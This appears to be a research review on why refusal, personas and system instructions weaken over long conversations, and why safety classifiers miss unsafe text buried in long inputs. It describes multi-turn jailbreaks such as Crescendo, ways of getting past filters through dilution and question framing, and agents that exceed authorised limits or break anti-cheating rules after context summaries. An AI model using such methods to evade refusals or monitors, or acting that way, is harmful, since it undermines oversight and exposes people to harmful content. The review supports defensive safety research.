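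The compliant direction less clearly represents a character. The researchers found it by contrasting instructions to answer every question fully with instructions to withhold information, evade and refuse, so it may simply track willingness to answer. Its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so it is not just the refusal direction reversed, which would give −1.

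The compliant direction had a slight positive similarity to the Assistant Axis, which the researchers computed for the same two models (0.10 and 0.13). Adding the compliant direction therefore moved the models a little towards the assistant end. The experiment shows that a direction other than the refusal direction can suppress refusal, but not that drifting away from the assistant does so. Because the researchers imposed the shift by steering, the experiment also doesn't show whether a long conversation would produce it.

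### Assigned characters fade

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) found in *Persistent Personas?* that models assigned a fictional character tend to drift back toward their defaults over a long conversation. This suggests that long conversations don't steadily draw models away from their defaults. The researchers used the system prompt to assign eight characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, to seven models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama-Nemotron and Gemini families. They then continued each conversation for more than 100 rounds, each consisting of one user message and one reply.

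In some conversations the user interviewed the character about its life and tastes, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan. The team used ten different lengths of each conversation, from none of it to all of it, and placed each one before a set of test questions. They could then measure the effect of length without generating a new conversation for every question.

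The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, and faster when the user wanted ordinary help. The models' answers to a personality questionnaire moved from those expected of the character towards those of the same model with no character assigned. The number of word patterns that distinguished the two fell by 41 per cent. The longest conversations contained between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, well within every model's context window.

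Over the same period, models with an assigned character refused more harmful questions. They initially answered more of these questions than the same models without a character, then approached the default refusal rate. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered a question about causing someone pain when asked at the start, but refused it after 102 rounds of interview. Refusals of harmless questions also rose in the interviews, but not in the conversations about ordinary tasks, so part of the increase in the interviews came from general caution.

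These experiments come close to a comparison that Salmani and Lewis did not make. Their simulated users pursued a harmful goal for up to 51 replies, whereas here the conversation was long and harmless until a harmful question at the end. Refusal did not weaken, which suggests that the user's pressure or the model's earlier concessions weakened it in the other study. However, the two studies used different models, and most of the models here had been assigned a character that they could lose during the conversation.

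The results also fit reasonably well with those on the Assistant Axis. Ordinary tasks kept models near their default character in one study and brought them back to it in the other. In a therapy-like conversation, the user's messages keep pulling the model away from that default, whereas the instruction to play Lestat appears only once and ends up further back as the conversation grows. The interviews are harder to explain this way, because the character still faded, though more slowly, even when the user kept asking about it. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing text dilutes the effect of the original instruction, but they did not look inside the models.

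### One jump or many small steps?

Studies that look inside models during harmful conversations give different accounts of how refusal fails. In one account, the model stays in a harmless-looking state throughout the conversation, while in another it switches to such a state almost at once.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, support the first. They studied Crescendo, an attack that leads up to a harmful answer through a series of questions that each look innocent. They took five conversations in which Crescendo had worked on Llama 3 8B, kept the final harmful answer fixed, and varied how many of the preceding turns the model read before it. They recorded the model's internal states at the answer's tokens.

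A probe classified each of these states as harmful or benign. The team had trained it on single-turn exchanges, and it was 99.7 per cent accurate on new examples. The probe generally classified more of the answer as harmful when the context held only the last exchange, and less of it as earlier turns were added. When a direct harmful request replaced the conversation, the probe consistently rated the same answer as more harmful.

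Bullwinkel and colleagues propose that no single turn of the conversation contains enough explicit harm to trigger refusal. In their account, the model stays in a benign region from one turn to the next and may never cross out of it, even though by the final turn the context supplies everything needed for a harmful answer.

The team kept the final answer the same and added earlier turns to the context, starting with the one just before the final exchange. That first added turn usually produced the largest change, so the immediately preceding turn strongly affects how the model represents an answer. The experiment did not follow the model forward through a conversation, so this result does not show that refusal fails suddenly. It also concerns an answer that already exists, whereas refusal has to take hold just before the model begins to answer.

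The researchers ran two further tests to find which part of the conversation was responsible. When they blocked attention to the model's own earlier replies, more of the final answer looked harmful in some conversations, but little changed in others. When they presented the whole conversation as one user message, the results were almost identical to the original. The second result is hard to reconcile with the idea that earlier replies matter because they reveal the model's character. Liu and colleagues found that reckless advice had a large effect when presented as an assistant's earlier answers and almost none when presented as documents. Perhaps a conversation pasted into one message still reads enough like a conversation to have the same effect.

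The model's internal states also help explain why circuit breakers worked much less well against Crescendo than against single-turn attacks. Circuit breakers are a form of training that disrupts a model's internal states when it produces harmful content. In earlier work, they reduced the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8 per cent. Crescendo still succeeded in 54.2 per cent of automated attempts on a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, compared with 64.2 per cent on the ordinary version. The training examples for the circuit breakers had come from single exchanges, and the model's states during Crescendo conversations looked more like its states for the benign examples than for the harmful ones.

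### A large drop in the first turn

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, give the second account. They also studied Llama 3 8B, using an attack that sets up a role in the first turn and adapts to the model's replies over later ones. They measured the refusal component at the final layer:

| Point in the conversation | Refusal component |
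|---|---|
| Direct harmful request | 2.35 |
| After turn 1 | 0.13 |
| After turn 2 | 0.08 |
| After turn 3 | −0.008 |

Li and colleagues describe one large move out of the refusal region, followed by small steps within the region of compliance. The first step accounts for 94 per cent of the total fall. They conclude that the right opening can remove refusal at once rather than gradually.

The first step, however, compares two different prompts. The direct request was explicit, while the first turn of the conversation assigned a role and worded the request more mildly. A milder request should produce a smaller refusal component even without a conversation, and Li and colleagues note that harmless conversations also have low refusal components. The drop therefore shows how much the opening changed the model's state, but gives little evidence about the effect of accumulating turns.

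In their other tests, conversation history had a real but limited effect. Without it, the attack's success rate on the same model fell from 94 per cent to roughly 70. The model complied less often with the same final request when the researchers shuffled the earlier turns, cut some out or inserted a refusal. A refusal had the strongest effect when it came late or replaced the first turn. The effect of order is a problem for the Bayesian equation for character, which counts examples regardless of their order, although shuffling may also lower compliance by making the conversation incoherent.

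During the attack, the researchers also replaced each refusal in the conversation history with a harmless substitute, so the refusal was missing from later turns. A real conversation would keep the refusal, which made compliance less likely in these tests. Two other attacks moved the model's state a shorter distance, and it kept returning towards the refusal region. Whether refusal disappears suddenly or gradually may therefore depend on the conversation.

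One harmless exchange before a harmful request seems to change little inside the model. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B 200 harmful requests, first alone and then after a harmless question on a related topic and the model's reply. For each request, they averaged the cosine similarity between the model's internal state and the refusal direction over all layers. The average was positive for 93.0 per cent of the requests alone and 89.5 per cent after the exchange, a difference of seven requests.

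These percentages are not refusal rates, and a count of positive values can miss a large decline that stays above zero. Still, the contrast with the fall from 2.35 to 0.13 is useful because Kwon and colleagues added a turn without changing the harmful request, while Li and colleagues also changed the request and its setting. The wording and framing of a first turn probably matter much more than just having another turn.

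### What the pictures can show

Both studies rely partly on plots that reduce states with thousands of numbers to points on a page. The studies used different methods, and their plots support different conclusions.

Bullwinkel and colleagues used principal component analysis and plotted only two directions. Points far apart on such a plot do differ, but points that overlap may also differ in directions the plot leaves out. For example, (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 9) are 9 units apart but land on the same spot if a plot shows only the first two coordinates. In the ordinary Llama model, the two plotted directions contained only 6.7 per cent of the variance, and even the harmful and benign training examples barely separated. The examples separated clearly in the model with circuit breakers, which had been trained to push them apart.

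The probe avoids this loss because it uses every dimension. But it was trained on single exchanges, and a long conversation differs from those in many ways besides harmfulness. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have responded to one of these other differences.

Li and colleagues inferred a large first move followed by small steps partly from t-SNE plots. t-SNE keeps points that are close neighbours in the full space close on the page, but it may stretch crowded regions and compress empty ones to fit everything in. Distances between groups and the lengths of steps between points therefore do not reliably show how far a state has moved, and a long arrow followed by several short ones could be partly an effect of the plotting method. The refusal components are better evidence for the large first drop because they come from the full state.

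Even those numbers depend on a direction found in short prompts keeping its meaning as the conversation continues. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that information a model represents as factual at the beginning of a conversation may be represented as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. The changes mostly affect information relevant to the conversation, while the representation of general knowledge tends to stay stable. Steering along the same direction can also have very different effects at different points in the conversation.

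*Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) found a more orderly change in a direction for agreement. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each turn of a discussion and compared the resulting directions. Each direction was most similar to those from neighbouring turns, and the directions became more alike as the discussion progressed, so the researchers derived one direction from all the turns together.

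If the refusal direction behaves similarly, a falling refusal component could mean that the signal has weakened or moved to a slightly different direction. The same doubt applies to the Assistant Axis, which was derived mainly from single answers to short questions. For the axis, the replays reduce this doubt somewhat, because capping along the original axis still changed the model's behaviour late in the conversation.

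### An incomplete recovery

Later text in a conversation can restore a harmful meaning that earlier wording had softened. In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) tested whether refusal returns along with the meaning. They first noticed the problem in image generators. After blocking a sign that stated a harmful claim, the generators would often produce one that posed the claim as a question and added a tick. The researchers then switched to text to study the internals of Qwen3.5-VL-27B.

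Researchers wrote 108 sets of prompts, each with one claim in three forms: a plain statement, a question, and the question followed by "Yes", which endorses the claim again. The model refused 29.6 per cent of the statements, 8.3 per cent of the questions, and 19.4 per cent of the questions followed by "Yes". Adding "Yes" therefore restored about half of the refusals lost by turning the statement into a question.

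The internal signal behaved similarly. In 99 of 105 further samples, turning the statement into a question lowered the refusal component at the end of the prompt, and adding "Yes" reversed 63 per cent of the decline. Although this recovery was only partial, the model had picked up the meaning that "Yes" restored. In the 13 original sets where it refused only the plain statement, its response to the version with "Yes" added always endorsed the claim.

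For each of these 13 cases, Xu and colleagues then subtracted the model's states for the question with "Yes" from its states for the plain statement, over the last 21 positions at layer 52. They added the difference at those positions while the model read the question with "Yes", and refusal returned in 12 cases. This was expected, because the addition replaced the states there with ones from a prompt the model had refused.

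The researchers split the difference into two parts. The first lay along the direction in which the question had originally moved the state, and adding it alone restored refusal in 11 cases. Adding the second part or random directions restored refusal in none. When the researchers removed the refusal direction from the first part at the last two positions, adding what was left restored refusal in only one case. Refusal therefore failed in these cases largely because the refusal signal had not fully recovered.

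They also averaged the missing difference over the 13 cases and added it to new prompts. This restored refusal in 11 of 15, while random directions restored it in at most two. It also made the model refuse 2 of 26 harmless prompts that it had previously answered.

The final word restored the harmful meaning, but the question before it still kept the refusal signal low. This complicates the finding that a model's position on the Assistant Axis mostly follows the latest message. The prompts were short, so they provide no evidence about the effect of length.

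## Does the model stop attending to its system instructions?

Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggested that models gradually lose an assigned character because the growing conversation dilutes the instruction that set it. A developer's safety rules could weaken in the same way. System instructions stay in the context, and the model can still attend to them, but their length is fixed while the text competing with them for attention grows.

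### How dilution works

Suppose an attention head gives each of S instruction tokens a score that is higher by g than the score of each of n other tokens. Softmax weights depend only on differences between scores, so the other tokens may as well score zero. Each of them then adds e⁰ = 1 to the total, and each instruction token adds e^g. The attention share of the instructions is

share = S·e^g ÷ (S·e^g + n)

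With 200 instruction tokens and g = 4, the instructions have a total weight of 200 × 54.6, or about 10,920. Their share of attention falls to half when the other text reaches that many tokens. Once the other text is much longer than that, doubling its length roughly halves the share.

Rearranging the formula gives the gap that the head would need to keep the share constant:

g = ln(n) + ln(share ÷ (1 − share)) − ln(S)

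Only the first term changes as the context grows, so the gap has to grow with the logarithm of n, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in n.

| Other tokens | Share if g = 4 | g needed for a 52% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92% | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 52% | 4.0 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 6.3 |

Under the formula, instructions need not lose much attention at practical lengths. A head with a gap of 10 would still give them 98 per cent of its attention at 100,000 tokens. Real heads also don't score all other text equally, and a recent message that contradicts the instructions may score as high as they do.

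### Drift within eight rounds

The hypothesis that dilution makes chatbots drop their instructions comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They wrote 100 system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", which set a language, an answer format, a character or facts to remember, among other things. They then had two copies of a model, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. To test one copy at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a fixed question and scored the answer with a short program, for example one that detects French.

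In a test of 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own instructions and began to follow its partner's, which it could only have learned from the partner's messages. GPT-3.5 kept to its own instructions better, but its score still dropped by 10 per cent.

The team then tracked the attention share of the system prompt in 12 conversations with the smaller LLaMA2-7B. In the one attention head they present, the share stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Simple dilution does not predict this pattern, because every added token should lower the share, including those the model writes.

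Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Tokens the model writes stay within the range of directions that earlier tokens already cover, while a user's tokens add new ones. They prove a version of this for a simplified transformer with no MLPs or normalisation, but the proof is about the range of directions, not the attention share. They also acknowledge that they have shown only that attention and compliance decline together. Even that evidence is indirect, because they measured attention in one model and drift in another.

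Researchers tested whether fading attention to the system prompt causes the model to stop following it. They used split-softmax, which raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, with k between 0 and 1, and scales down the other shares so that the total is still 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 0.25 becomes 0.5, and a share of 0.04 becomes 0.2. This made LLaMA2-chat-70B follow its instructions more consistently, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Smaller values of k improved compliance further and lowered the MMLU score more.

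For the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax did at least as well overall as repeating the system prompt before the user's messages. It did better in the early rounds but worse in the later ones. This fits the hypothesis poorly, since dilution should do the most damage late in a conversation.

### Newer models and other causes

More recent models still drift from their instructions. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 play students with ADHD in 28-turn conversations. Restating the full description of the student at intervals reduced drift by 35 to 38 per cent. Each restatement stayed in the context for only one reply, so the remaining drift does not rule out dilution as a cause.

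In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the share of Qwen3-8B's replies that were fluent and expressed the concept named in its system prompt fell from 91 to 71 per cent over 20 turns. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes a benchmark in which accuracy fell over 50 turns by more than 11 per cent on a single rule and by more than 38 per cent on several rules at once. It reports that repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt often restores compliance to 90–100 per cent.

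Dilution alone doesn't easily explain such a strong effect of repetition. In the example above, if both copies had the same gap, a second copy of the instructions would double S but raise their share at 100,000 tokens from 10 to only 18 per cent. The position of the second copy, right before the answer, probably matters more than the added tokens.

In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) show that compliance also depends on what the earlier replies contain. They put a rule in the first user message, such as "Respond in bullet points", and then added up to 49 prewritten exchanges. In one version every assistant reply followed the rule, and in another every reply broke it. At 50 turns, the question-and-answer conversations averaged 4,745 and 4,865 tokens, so dilution should have been about the same in both. Yet all four Gemma and Llama models complied much more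 often when the earlier replies had followed the rule, and this effect grew as the conversations got longer.

Some rules also last longer than others. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in long sessions, agents start breaking prohibitions in their system prompt but keep carrying out required actions. It attributes the failures to dilution, but dilution should affect both kinds of rule equally if they appear together in the same prompt. Required actions may persist because each one leaves an example in the context for the model to continue, while obeying a prohibition does not.

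Models also don't always become steadily worse at following rules. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), coding agents still followed a rule 55 per cent of the time after breaking it once. *Drift No More* (2025) treats drift as a fluctuation within limits instead of an inevitable decline.

Steering can help separate dilution from other effects of a long conversation, because it acts on the internal state at every token and does not depend on attention finding an instruction. The method in *DIAL* (2026) still weakened over ten turns, so something other than dilution of an instruction must have contributed. Training the method on examples with unrelated earlier turns raised its score at the tenth turn from 0.75 to at least 1.33. However, with the best steering method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, the share of replies that expressed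 the target concept rose from 95 to 98 per cent over 20 turns, although the replies became less fluent.

### A theorem about forgetting

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, formalizes dilution mathematically. The name comes from the physics of black holes, which retain almost no trace of the matter that formed them. Xiang asks how much of a prompt remains in a model's internal state after *t* more tokens. To test this, Xiang places two different prompts before the same human-written text and compares the model's states along that text. Because the text is identical, any difference must come from the prompts.

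The proof starts with a dilution lemma. If every attention score lies between −B and B, a token's weight can be at most e^B ÷ (N·e^(−B)), where N is the number of tokens the head can see. This equals e^(2B) ÷ N. A prompt of P tokens can therefore never receive more than

P·e^(2B) ÷ N

of a head's attention. However strongly the head favours the prompt, this ceiling falls as the context grows.

A prompt can also influence later positions indirectly. Tokens that come after it absorb some of its content, and still later tokens can read that content from them. Xiang calls this relay and proves that it slows forgetting only slightly. In a model with L layers, the difference between the two runs is at most

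C × P × (L + ln *t*)^(L−1) ÷ *t*

where C depends on the model and not on the length of the text. The logarithm grows so slowly that the division by *t* eventually wins.

The theorem applies to standard softmax transformers that normalise the input to each part of a layer. Attention scores must stay bounded, and the states that the model normalises must not come close to zero length. Xiang checked this last condition on the texts in the experiments but did not prove that it always holds. The theorem does not cover models whose attention reaches back only a fixed distance, or models that scale up their attention scores as the context grows. Such scaling could provide the growing gap that the dilution formula requires.

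For trained models, the bound is too loose to be useful at realistic lengths. In the early layers of Pythia-160M, a small open model, the highest and lowest attention scores typically differed by 17 or 18, and e^17 is about 24 million. For a prompt of about 26 tokens, the upper limit on the attention it receives would fall below 100 per cent only after hundreds of millions of tokens.

The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. In trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the difference between the two runs shrank roughly in proportion to *t*^(−α). Beyond the first layers, α was mostly between 0.55 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, the difference falls to about a quarter when the text becomes ten times as long. It shrank at the same rate whether the two prompts were unrelated or differed by one word.

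Xiang then tried to cancel dilution by raising the prompt's attention scores by an amount that grew with the logarithm of the context length. In a late layer of the trained Pythia-160M, α fell from 0.65 to 0.25. Applying the same increase to an equally long stretch of the following text lowered α only to 0.53, so dilution seems to cause much of the forgetting in this model. However, the intervention disrupted the model, raising perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 16 per cent. The models in these experiments had no chat training, and the prompts were ordinary sentences, not rules.

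The theorem covers only what the model retains of the prompt when the same text follows different prompts. If the model writes the later text itself, that text can carry information about the prompt. After 512 tokens of free writing, a classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the text alone with 81 to 84 per cent accuracy, although it could no longer detect the prompt's details, wording or genre. For example, each French sentence makes another French sentence more likely, even if little of the original prompt is left in the model's state. This could also explain Robinette and colleagues' finding that earlier replies which followed a rule helped the model keep following it.

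### Attention sinks

These experiments also showed that attention weight is a poor measure of a prompt's influence. One reason is that some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a lot of weight without carrying useful content. A head's weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. In trained models, it often goes to the first token of the context or to separators within the prompt.

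Sinks are a particular problem for studies of system instructions because both tend to be at the start of the context. Suppose a head gives 60 per cent of its attention to the first token, 10 per cent to the rules and 30 per cent to everything else. Anyone who counts the first token as part of the instructions will record 70 per cent. If the sink later falls to 30 per cent and the rules rise to 15, the recorded share falls to 45 per cent, even though the rules now receive more attention.

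Li and colleagues added up the attention weights on all system prompt tokens without separating out sinks. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) proposes using average attention to the opening prompt in the last layer as a warning sign of lost instructions. This measure could also count attention to sinks as attention to instructions. The error may be smaller in newer models such as Qwen3-Next and GPT-oss, whose designs suppress sinks, according to *Attention Drift* (2026).

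Attention weights also miss relay, because a head that reads a recent token may be collecting prompt content that the token absorbed earlier. Xiang followed Pythia-160M through its training and found that attention to the prompt predicted the rate of forgetting only during a short period. Before that period the weights missed relay, and after it sinks dominated them. Forgetting began before sinks appeared, so sinks distorted the measurement but did not start the forgetting.

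An agent's internal state can also carry information about its task. In *Goal-Drift Probes*, probes identified with 83.4 per cent accuracy which type of task a Qwen2.5-7B agent was doing, and could predict failures three steps ahead. The accuracy figure alone does not show whether the information survived in the runs that failed.

### Does restoring attention restore compliance?

A more direct test is to raise attention to the instructions and see whether the model follows them better. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) compares three ways to do this. PASTA lowers the attention weight of all other text in selected heads. InstABoost adds the same bonus to the instructions' attention scores in every head. SpotLight comes closest to undoing dilution, because it adjusts its bonus so that the instructions always receive at least a target share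 of attention.

*Spotlight Your Instructions* (2026) reports that the last method improved instruction following in models of various sizes without harming performance. The conference version of the InstABoost paper, *Instruction Following by Principled Attention Boosting of Large Language Models*, proves that boosting attention to instructions makes them harder for other text to override, but warns that too much boosting suppresses information the task requires.

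If models fail because the share of attention going to the system instructions shrinks with length, a bonus that grows with length should work better than a constant one. Xiang compared the two on chat versions of Qwen2.5 told to answer only in French. The growing bonus raised the share of long outputs that were entirely in French from 31 to 94 per cent in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and from 84 to between 94 and 100 per cent in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the larger model, a constant bonus with the same average size worked just as well.

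The result was similar when the larger model held eight-turn conversations with a user who wrote in English. It stayed in French throughout 78 per cent of conversations without a bonus, 84 or 91 per cent with a growing bonus, and 84 or 88 per cent with a constant one. With only 32 conversations per condition, these differences could be due to chance. In long single answers, the bonus also made the larger model start writing about the instruction itself more often.

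These tests show that attention to instructions affects compliance, but not that lost attention caused compliance to fail. Increasing attention could restore compliance whatever caused the failure, just as a strong push along the refusal direction can restore refusal whatever weakened it. A better test would raise the share of attention on the instructions only to its level in a short context.

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rhea*, also blame dilution, but they changed the context rather than the attention weights. Their system picks out lasting instructions and places them at the front of every prompt. It sorts earlier exchanges by relevance to the current question, keeping the most relevant in full, compressing the model's replies in others and dropping the rest. On Mistral-7B, this raised an instruction-following score from 5.76 to 8.18 out of 10. When the instructions weren't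 stored separately, the score fell to 1.95, because the system classed them as irrelevant to the current question and removed them.

The gain has several possible explanations. Deleting all of the model's earlier replies, while keeping the instructions in front, already gave a score of 7.89. This shortens the context, which should help if the dilution hypothesis is correct, but it also removes replies that broke the rules and might have served as bad examples. Hong and colleagues also fine-tuned the model, and their main results include no measurements of attention. A model can also break a rule that is kept in front. In a sample conversation from *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026), which describes a closely related system, the model broke its rule in the fourth turn and followed it again in the tenth.

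### When a summary deletes the rule

An agent can also stop following a rule because the rule is no longer in its context. When a long task fills the context window, the software running the agent replaces older text with a summary, a step known as compaction. If the summary omits a rule, the model can't attend to it, so no adjustment to attention can bring it back.

Such omissions are common. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined summaries of programming tasks that came with three kinds of rule against cheating. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 of the three per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints. More generally, summaries lost 6.2 per cent of feature requirements but 36.8 per cent of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a lost feature requirement from the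 files it has already written, but those files don't record what it was told not to do.

*Governance Decay* (2026) measured how often agents broke a policy under different ways of shortening the context. They broke it in 38 per cent of cases when the software kept only the most recent text and in 26 per cent when a model summarised the context. They never broke it when the software kept the oldest turn, which contained the policy. Over four rounds of summarising, violations rose from 0 to 78 per cent. The violation rate depended on which model wrote the summary, not on which model acted on it.

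*The Missing Boundary* (2026) distinguishes the effect of deleting instructions from the effect of a long context. Agents never exceeded their authorised limits when they had the full context or a summary that included the limits, but they did so in 87 per cent of cases when the summary omitted them. The full context was the longest of the three, so the extra length did not lead agents to exceed their limits in these tasks.

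OpenAI reported that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs in real deployments. The cause could be fading attention, deleted text or both. Checking whether an instruction was still in the context when the model broke it would show whether deletion was responsible.

### Refusal without system instructions

Chat models refuse most harmful requests even without system instructions, because training has built this behaviour into their weights. Diluted attention to the system instructions can therefore directly explain only the loss of rules stated there, such as an order never to disclose the names of internal servers. *Governance Decay* similarly finds that training helps to protect general norms, while rules specific to one deployment exist only in the context.

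Li and colleagues warn that a chatbot which drifts from its safety instructions becomes easier to jailbreak, but they did not measure refusal.

Dilution could also strengthen refusal by weakening a permissive instruction or an assigned character. That would fit the results at middle context lengths in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, and the long conversations in which refusals rose as characters faded. When a context opens with both a safety rule and a permissive instruction, extra text dilutes both, and the effect on refusal depends on which loses more influence.

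A direct test would place the same harmful request at the end of the same long conversation, once with a safety rule in the system prompt and once without. If refusal weakened equally in both cases, reduced attention to the rule could not be the cause.

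## Does the model lose track of the harmful request among other text?

Surrounding text can draw attention away from a harmful request, just as it can from system instructions. If the parts of the model that detect harm receive too little information from the request, they may never trigger a refusal.

The most detailed measurements of this effect come from safety classifiers, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Developers run them alongside chat models to screen prompts and answers. Classifiers are easier to study than chat models because they only have to detect harm and usually output a single word. But they don't answer requests, which limits what we can learn from them about chat models.

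### Separating length from dilution

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 13 open classifiers on unsafe texts surrounded by harmless ones. They took labelled examples from 17 existing test sets and placed each among English Wikipedia passages, after discarding any passage that a classifier flagged when it was shown alone. The inputs ranged from 256 to 32,768 words.

They measured recall, the share of unsafe texts that a classifier labels unsafe. Average recall fell from 76.0 per cent at 256 words to 25.1 per cent at 32,768. Most classifiers also became more likely to label safe texts safe, so the errors were mainly unsafe texts labelled safe. The table shows how much the classifiers differed.

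| Classifier | Recall at 256 words | At 4,096 words | At 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (strict setting) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

Some of the worst results partly reflect failures to follow the output format. On the longest inputs, 39.7 per cent of WildGuard's outputs were not valid verdicts, and the researchers counted these as errors.

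To separate the effect of length from that of the unsafe text's shrinking share, Chen, Wu and Hu built a second set of inputs filled entirely with copies of the unsafe text. Average recall then fell by only 17.9 points, from 85.4 to 67.5 per cent, compared with 50.9 points when the surrounding text was harmless. This suggests that dilution accounts for about two thirds of the larger loss. Chu, Qu and colleagues likewise found that the proportion of hateful text affected chat models more than input length did.

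The comparison may underestimate the effect of length. Each copy of an unsafe text gives the classifier another chance to detect the harm, which could hide a drop in detection that length would cause if the text appeared only once.

The dilution formula does not include position, yet in prompts of 16,384 words, recall was 30.9 points higher when the unsafe text was at the start or end than when it was further in. The topic of the surrounding Wikipedia passages had a smaller effect. Recall was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher when they resembled the unsafe text, perhaps because similar passages kept related concepts active in the model.

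Recall also fell when the harmless text was something other than encyclopedia articles. In six of the classifiers, it fell by 41 points with real conversations, 35 points with computer code and 33 points with Chinese text.

These failures can also distort research on chat models, because many studies use these classifiers to judge replies. Llama Guard 4, which Salmani and Lewis used to label replies, recognised 55.5 per cent of unsafe texts at 256 words and 7.3 per cent at 32,768 words. Researchers who gave it a long conversation all at once could miss most of the harmful content.

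### From attention to verdict

Chen, Wu and Hu then measured attention in six of the classifiers from the last token of the input, where the verdict forms, and averaged it over all heads and layers. They split this attention into the shares going to the unsafe text, the harmless text around it, and everything else, such as the first token and the template. Counting the last group separately keeps attention sinks from inflating the share of the unsafe text.

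The unsafe text's share of attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest inputs and the longest, which were 128 times as long. It would have fallen much more if the heads had spread their attention evenly. When copies of the unsafe text filled the input, the unsafe text's share was higher at the longest length than at the shortest.

The next step in the chain is the decision margin, the model's score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe". The model classifies a text as unsafe when the margin is positive. When harmless text surrounded the unsafe text, the average margin shrank in all six classifiers, and in several of them the margins of many unsafe texts fell below zero. When the unsafe text was repeated instead, the margins did not generally decline.

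That last result does not explain the 17.9-point loss with repeated text. The figure is an average over all 13 classifiers, so much of it may come from classifiers whose internals the team did not examine. Possible causes include context window limits and text positions later than any in the classifier's training data.

Attention, margin and recall could all fall with length without affecting one another. To check this, the researchers calculated partial correlations, which here measure how closely two of these quantities move together after removing the effect of length. They used 48 data points, one for each of the six classifiers at each of eight lengths.

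| Pair | Correlation | Partial correlation, removing length |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The margin decides the verdict, so it is almost bound to correlate strongly with recall. The correlation between attention and margin is more informative. At 0.65, it means that differences in attention account for about 42 per cent of the variation in the margin that length leaves unexplained (0.65² ≈ 0.42). The three partial correlations also imply that attention and recall are almost unrelated (about 0.05) among cases with the same length and margin. This is consistent with attention affecting the verdict through the margin.

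It does not prove the chain is causal, as Chen, Wu and Hu acknowledge. Much of the remaining variation may come from differences between classifiers. A better-trained classifier might attend more to unsafe text and also judge it more accurately for other reasons, which would produce the same correlations.

### How much do the selected heads explain?

A small number of heads did much of the reading. In each classifier, the 5 per cent of heads that attended most to the unsafe text supplied between 28 and 52 per cent of all the attention it received. To find heads that picked out unsafe text consistently, the researchers calculated each head's selectivity:

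selectivity = (attention to unsafe text ÷ its length) ÷ (attention to surroundings ÷ their length)

Suppose a head gives 10 per cent of its attention to 100 unsafe tokens and 60 per cent to 10,000 harmless ones. Each unsafe token receives 0.1 per cent on average and each harmless token 0.006 per cent, so the selectivity, the ratio of the two, is about 17. The researchers selected the 5 per cent of heads that ranked highest across all lengths. Most of these heads were somewhat past the middle of the network.

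They tested two interventions on inputs of 8,192 to 32,768 words. The first hid everything except the unsafe text and the template, which raised recall from 47.8 to 70.2 per cent. The second showed the same amount of harmless text instead, and recall fell to 24.0 per cent, so the improvement did not come from shortening the input. The 24.0 per cent is surprisingly high, because the classifiers should have seen no unsafe text in that condition. They may have been raising false alarms, or the masking may not have hidden all of the unsafe text.

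The second intervention left the whole input visible but multiplied the selected heads' attention to the unsafe text by 2, 4 or 8, then rescaled the weights to add up to one. A head that had given the text 10 per cent of its attention would give it 18, 31 or 47 per cent. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same changes in randomly chosen heads slightly lowered recall.

Even the strongest boost therefore produced only about 28 per cent of the gain from hiding the surrounding text. A fourfold boost, which is close to the average loss of attention, produced about 17 per cent. By this measure, the attention these heads lose at the final token explains a fairly small part of the failure.

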